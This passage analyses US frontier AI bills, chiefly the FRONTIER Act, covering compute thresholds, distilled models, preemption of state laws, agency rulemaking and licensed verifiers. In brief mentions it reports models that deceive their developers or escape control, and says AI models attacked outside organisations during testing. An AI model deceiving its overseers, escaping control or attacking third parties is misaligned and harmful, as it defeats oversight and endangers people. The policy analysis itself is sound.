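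Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order suspending a model would also apply to later models distilled from it (trained in substantial part on its outputs), however little computation they took. But the Secretary could issue the first order only against a model above 10²⁶ operations, so a dangerous model below that threshold would not be covered unless it was distilled from a suspended one.

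An Under Secretary for AI Security would run most of this system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the act's definitions creates the post. The June draft at least gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and funding.

### A threshold that could only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years. The bill gives no power to lower them or to replace training compute with another measure.

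This limit conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. In doing so, the Under Secretary must take account of advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. But an Under Secretary who concluded that models trained with 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous could not cover them without a new law from Congress.

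The sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that no official could extend the law to them. That concern is reasonable, and Arnold and Bernardo give it as one reason legislators are reluctant to delegate definitions. But the spending tests already protect small companies from the heaviest duties, so Congress could allow a lower compute threshold without imposing audits on them.

A higher threshold would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule, the same delay that Congress originally imposed on changes to the MTOPS limits.

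The bill also has a drafting error in the clause that delegates this power. It refers to the computing threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 and has no subsection (l). The definition of a frontier model is number 12, and l is the twelfth letter, so the drafters evidently changed the labels from letters to numbers without updating the references. The references to the revenue and spending thresholds have the same error. These errors make the bill less coherent, even though all its definitions are in one place. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but a developer challenging a new threshold would have another argument.

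### What preemption would remove

The definition of a critical safety incident shows how legislators can learn from one another's wording. Under the state acts, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The June draft dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it also left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill put deception back in the definition and still required no injury for loss of control. The bill would require a company to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if the model responsible was above the threshold.

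The sponsors could make these improvements because other texts already existed, but if their bill became law as introduced, no state could try a better definition for its own incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's, New York's and Illinois's acts as the preemption clause's targets. States would keep authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft.

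The preemption clause is still broader than the federal duties. Developers would have to report only incidents involving frontier models, but states could not require reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, below the frontier threshold, escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone. Federal law would not require a report, and states probably could not require one either. If the threshold were too high, officials would be unlikely to find out, because the evidence would come from models below it.

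The clause is also uncertain because it bars "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that its obligations are not new, as they have applied since January 2026. The sponsors plainly mean to displace them, but a court would start from the words of the statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

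Supporters of preemption could reply that the states have hardly used their freedom, because all three adopted the same definition of a frontier model. Preemption would therefore mostly prevent experiments that nobody has tried yet, such as a capability test or a rule for distilled models. The European Union would also keep its different threshold. But comparing states is more useful to Congress than comparing the United States with the European Union, since the courts, the constitution and most of the companies are the same.

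Three years of preemption would do less damage than permanent preemption, but it could still interfere with the states' first reviews of their laws. If the June draft had become law at the end of 2026, its preemption would have lasted until the end of 2029. New York's and Illinois's first official reviews of their acts fall within that period, so both states would have been reviewing laws they could not enforce.

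### Bills that leave stronger state laws in force

By early December, Congress had three main proposals: a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER Act drops the most disputed part of the July version. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

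Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Schiff had also called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, arguing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could make every company accept them. Requiring approval before release makes mistakes in a definition more serious. If the definition is too broad, harmless products wait for a permit, and if it is too narrow, a dangerous model doesn't need one. The definition in a duty to report incidents can be wrong in the same ways, but a developer wrongly included only has to file some documents.

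The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act against third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators inside a company could notice a dangerous model before it crosses any threshold, and liability would depend on actual harm rather than a forecast of it. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already attacked outside organisations during testing in 2026.

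These bills treat federal law as a minimum. States could add duties, and Congress could see whether the additions were workable. It may not always be clear which law is stricter. A state might replace the compute threshold with a capability test that covered a dangerous distilled model but exempted a harmless large one. That law would be stricter for one company and more lenient for another. Congress could avoid this by letting states add models and duties without excusing anyone from federal duties.

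A Senate draft under negotiation in September took a different approach. It combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reaction. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could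 suspend a model. The draft would also have displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

One criticism was that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover small firms. Price trends support this. If 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million in 2024, and chips' performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, the same training will cost about $1.4 million in 2029, which many start-ups could afford. Legislators could still use a low threshold for notification and reserve the expensive duties for companies that spend heavily, as the FRONTIER Act does.

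Safety advocates complained instead that the draft was too weak. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act because Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and made it much harder to block a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

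Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Rewriting it would not by itself answer the objections about courts and evaluators. Anthropic's draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act were fairly close on preemption. Both displaced state law on the same three subjects, though the FRONTIER Act also made its own procedure the only way to block a model as an imminent catastrophic risk. The important difference was that a company would have to go to court under the FRONTIER Act to challenge an order already in force, while under Anthropic's draft the government would have to go to court and the model could stay in use until the government won.

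### How quickly an agency could update a definition

Giving an agency power over a definition does not guarantee quick changes. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the agency usually publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. Reaching the final rule takes anywhere from several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

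If an Under Secretary took a year to write a new threshold and then waited the FRONTIER Act's 180 days, the largest training run would grow about elevenfold in that time, assuming fivefold growth a year. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on AI chip exports in October 2023. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the comment period by statute. The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write its main rules on safety frameworks and verifiers, but sets no deadline for changing a threshold.

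Courts are now also less willing to accept an agency's reading of a statute. Under Chevron deference, federal judges had to accept an agency's interpretation if the law was ambiguous and the interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, but they decide for themselves what the statute means.

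A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress had authorised the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", and in 2010 the department defined the term to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today a court would choose whichever definition it thought more faithful to the statute. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who could define them, a developer just above an agency's threshold could bring a similar challenge.

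The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. It requires an agency that claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted that authority. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in 2022, in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a case about emissions from power stations. An agency that relied on vague wording to require licenses for dozens of widely used AI models might well lose on this ground.

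Explicit delegation reduces both risks. Under *Loper Bright*, an agency can still define a term when Congress has told it to, and the major questions doctrine also requires a clear instruction. But the instruction has to cover the metric as well as the number. In 2006 officials replaced MTOPS by treating a power to set a new level as a power to change the unit, which a court today might not allow.

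A delegation can also be too wide. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935, but some justices want a stricter one. The safest clause would therefore name the definition the agency may change, let the agency change it in either direction or switch to other measures, and state which dangers the definition is meant to cover. The FRONTIER Act names the definition and states the purpose, but allows changes in only one direction.

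### Building the institutions first

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield would start with institutions that can make rules and leave much of the rules' content until later. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), she and two co-authors proposed that developers register their largest models with the government and confidentially disclose information about them. Legislators could create a registry without deciding which precautions are adequate. Officials would learn which models exist and who controls them, and if the government later set conditions for registration, it could refuse to register models that did not meet them.

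The registry is a direct answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because it creates the means of control before anyone knows exactly what to control. Legislators would still have to define which models belong in it, but they could define them broadly because registering a harmless model puts little burden on its developer. Officials could then use the entries to write a narrower definition for the more demanding duties.

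The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker version of this idea. It would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they file a yearly statement with the Under Secretary. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about its models. Officials could use it to contact a company after an incident, though they would need other sources for the information required to revise a threshold.

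The bill's licensed verifiers are closer to another of Hadfield's proposals, from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which she wrote with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Tests could change much faster than the FRONTIER Act itself, because an applicant for a licence must explain how its tests will keep pace with changes in AI, and the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete.

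Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for this reason. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. He wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. But the July bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A bad verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, so the system depends on an official with enough staff and evidence to revoke licences.

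### What fills the gap without a statute

The federal government can act on frontier AI even without a federal frontier law. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary programme for developers to share models with the government before release. The same month, it used existing export control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Mythos and Fable 5, because of cybersecurity concerns. According to American Action Forum, Anthropic withdrew the models from all its users, including Americans, to avoid the risk of breaking the order.

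An export directive has some advantages over the bills in Congress, because it doesn't depend on a compute threshold and the government can use it without waiting for an updated definition. But export law deals with foreign access, which is only part of the danger. An American could use a model for a cyberattack, and a model could escape during testing before the company had any users. The American Action Forum sees the episode as evidence that both developers and governments face uncertainty without a clear statutory framework.

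Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government could no longer use export law to suspend a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would instead have to issue an emergency order, state its basis and give the company a hearing if it asked for one. This would protect companies from improvised restrictions and let Congress see how officials used the power. The bill would provide neither the emergency power nor these safeguards for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the government would still have to rely on whatever older law seemed to fit.
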